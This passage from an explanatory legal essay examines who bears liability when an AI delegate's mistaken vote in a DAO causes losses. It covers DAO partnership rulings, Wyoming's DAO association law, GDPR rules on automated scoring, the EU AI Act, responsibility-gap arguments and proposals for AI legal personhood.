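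Samuels' theory was that partners are those able to take a meaningful part in running the business. Chhabria let the claims against three of the firms proceed:

- Paradigm had bought 10 percent of the tokens and, according to the complaint, guided Lido's development.
- Andreessen Horowitz had bought $70 million worth and announced that it would take part in governance.
- Dragonfly had used its votes to approve a sale of more tokens to itself.

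He dismissed the claim against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint showed only that it had bought tokens and that others had praised its expertise.

On this theory, the delegate's operator looks more like a partner than the people who lent it votes. In the invented case, the operator cast about a third of all votes, while each lender contributed 200, or about 0.02 percent. No single lender changed the result, since 600 of them would have had to withhold their votes just to produce a tie. The regulator's theory in the Ooki case could also make the lenders liable. A lender might reply that the operator cast the vote, but a court could treat the AI as the lender's tool and the vote as the lender's own.

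The ruling decided only whether the case could continue. Chhabria wrote that evidence might show a narrower partnership, perhaps of the founders alone, or one that included everyone who had voted or held a token. According to DL News, the general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm warned that even posting in a forum might now create liability, while another commentator called such reactions overblown. The second view fits the order better, because Chhabria dismissed the claims against the only firm not specifically alleged to have taken part in governance. There is no sign yet of a trial or final judgment. The latest news on Law360's page tracking coverage of the case, *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al* (2023), is a law firm's January 2025 request to help lead the case.

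Other cases have also centered on preliminary questions. In October 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that a DAO's alleged partners had waited too long to demand arbitration, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit* (2025). Goodwin's *Digital Currency & Blockchain Quarterly Litigation Update* (2026) describes a New York suit over claims that OceanDAO, related companies and its founders sold tokens promised to the community. As of February 2026, the defendants were preparing to argue that the court had no jurisdiction over them.

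Even deciding whether to respond to a lawsuit can be difficult. In *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, a 2024 proposal, Lido's members considered paying up to 200,000 DAI (about $200,000) for a motion to dismiss. Appearing in court might suggest that Lido was a legal entity, but not responding could lead to a default judgment like the one against Ooki. The members approved the payment.

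### Wyoming's shield for members

A DAO can reduce its members' risk by becoming a legal entity before anything goes wrong, as Hoppe (2026) recommends in *What Are the Legal Risks of Running a DAO*. Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming had limited liability for DAOs by 2023, according to Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners*.

Wyoming's Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act took effect on July 1, 2024. It lets a group of at least 100 members with a common nonprofit purpose become a legal entity separate from its members and use smart contracts as part of its rules. The entity can own property, sue and be sued. Its members are not liable for its debts merely because they are members.

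If the invented DAO had this status, the borrowers could sue the association and try to collect from its treasury. The lenders and other token holders would be much safer. The authors and the operator could still be sued for their own carelessness, because the protection covers only liability that comes from being a member.

A nonprofit association can run a business and pay members reasonable compensation for their work, but it must use its profits for its common purpose and cannot simply distribute them to token holders. That might rule out DAOs whose members expect dividends. Courts outside Wyoming would probably respect the association's separate status in many cases, but that status has rarely been tested in court. The act also does not require the association to hold enough money to cover losses, so it can protect members while leaving the borrowers unpaid.

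### Scores that decide about people

A low trust score can also harm someone without a vote. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The right doesn't apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

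In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this article to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and roughly how it was calculated, but would not disclose the weights. It also argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank might be unable to explain the score, and the rule would not apply to the agency that could.

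A wallet score could qualify under the same reasoning. Suppose a lending website automatically rejects every wallet with a risk score above 70. Three questions would then matter:

- **Is it about an identifiable person?** A wallet address can be personal data if someone has reasonable means of linking it to its owner. A score for a company or an AI agent often would not be, although a score for an agent that one person owns might reveal something about that person.
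- **Is the effect serious?** Refusing a loan probably counts. Blocking one website while its contracts remain reachable elsewhere, as Aave did, is a harder case.
- **Does the score largely determine the result?** An automatic cutoff would satisfy this test. If the provider only reports that a wallet received money from a sanctioned address and the website sets the rule, the website may be the one making the decision.

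An automated decision still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR if human review is only a formality. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. A screening service might also rely on a law that requires checks for fraud or sanctions, if that law includes suitable safeguards.

The Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A person is entitled to understand which data an automated decision used and how, and a complex formula alone does not meet that requirement. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. Someone whose wallet was blocked could use this right to discover a mistaken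 link. No EU court appears to have applied either ruling to a wallet score.

### What the EU AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act covers some scores more clearly than it covers AI votes. It classifies AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except when the purpose is to detect financial fraud. A wallet score that helps set a person's borrowing limit could therefore be high-risk, while one that looks only for stolen money might not be. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. They were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those for credit scoring until as late as December 2027.

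The Act's high-risk list does not mention votes on a private organization's software or money. It includes systems intended to influence elections and referendums, but that entry is aimed at public votes. An AI delegate would probably face lighter duties, such as telling the people it talks to that it is an AI. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, such as providing technical documentation to companies that build on their models.

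The Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the program that set Aave's faulty price limit would probably be exempt. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, can apply to a simple formula. The Act also gives the borrowers no right to compensation. Regulators could fine a company that violated the Act, and the borrowers might cite the violation as evidence of carelessness in a separate suit.

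### Whether anyone is responsible

These legal difficulties resemble one that the philosopher Andreas Matthias described earlier in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and can control it. The maker of a machine that keeps learning may be unable to predict what it will do. In his view, society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody can justly be blamed for some of their actions.

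The invented case seems to fit because the developer didn't know about the vote, the operator could not predict it and the lenders never saw the proposal. But all three could foresee that a language model would sometimes misread a proposal, and somebody chose to let it vote on prices without a second check. Deborah Johnson replied similarly in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a gap appears depends on the arrangements people make for a technology.

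Johnson's reply applies more strongly to the operator than to the lenders. Negligence law requires someone to predict only a risk that a careful person would have guarded against, not the exact mistake. The operator could have tested the agent on old upgrades or excluded price changes. A member who lent 200 votes after reading a short description had much less chance to discover the danger. Pointing to the choice to use AI therefore answers part of Matthias' argument, but it doesn't show how to divide $2 million among many people who each played a small part.

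Compensation also does not have to depend on blame. A law could require operators to carry insurance and pay for the harm their agents cause, however careful the operators were. Matthias' objection would still apply to punishing or condemning them.

Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), that the human nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after sensors failed, and the pilots had to handle a situation for which automation had poorly prepared them.

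A volunteer guardian with a 48-hour veto could end up in the same position. If the guardian had 40 proposals to check that weekend and no tool for testing prices, failing to stop the upgrade would be weak evidence of fault. A court should ask whether the guardian had enough time, information and authority to prevent the loss.

The partnership rulings could also discourage members from overseeing decisions. A large holder who reads proposals and argues against bad ones leaves more evidence of taking part in the business than one who delegates votes to an AI. If courts treated the first as a partner and the second as a passive investor, members would have a legal reason to stop paying attention. Limited liability for ordinary members would remove much of that incentive.

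### Legal personhood for AI agents

Some proposals would make the AI agent a legal person that could own property, sign contracts and be sued. Companies already have this status without being conscious or human. The borrowers could then sue the agent instead of tracing 1,500 lenders, and the agent could hold a reserve or insurance to pay them. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, partly so that the robots could compensate for any damage they caused.

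Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant opposed the idea in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), arguing that people could use artificial persons to avoid liability and that the law has no good way to hold those artificial persons to account. If the invented agent owned $50,000 and the operator owed nothing, the borrowers would recover 2.5 percent of their loss. A fine would deter the agent only if its designers had made it respond to the threat of one.

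This objection also applies to companies, since an underfunded company can leave its victims unpaid. But a company's directors can be personally liable for their own wrongdoing, and courts sometimes make owners pay if the owners abused the company's separate legal status. An AI with legal personhood would need equivalent rules, which would put liability back on the people behind it.

Lawmakers have mostly rejected legal personality for AI. The European Parliament reversed its position in October 2020, stating that AI systems did not need it. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognizing AI as a legal person. However, the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that US company law may already allow something similar. A person could set up a limited liability company, put software in charge through its operating agreement and then leave, so the company would have no human members.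 It is uncertain whether courts would accept such a company.

A DAO could give its users the main benefit of a new kind of legal person without creating one. It could require every operator of an AI delegate to be an identifiable company with insurance that grows with the number of votes it controls. The borrowers would then have a fund to claim from, and they could still sue the operator if the fund ran out.
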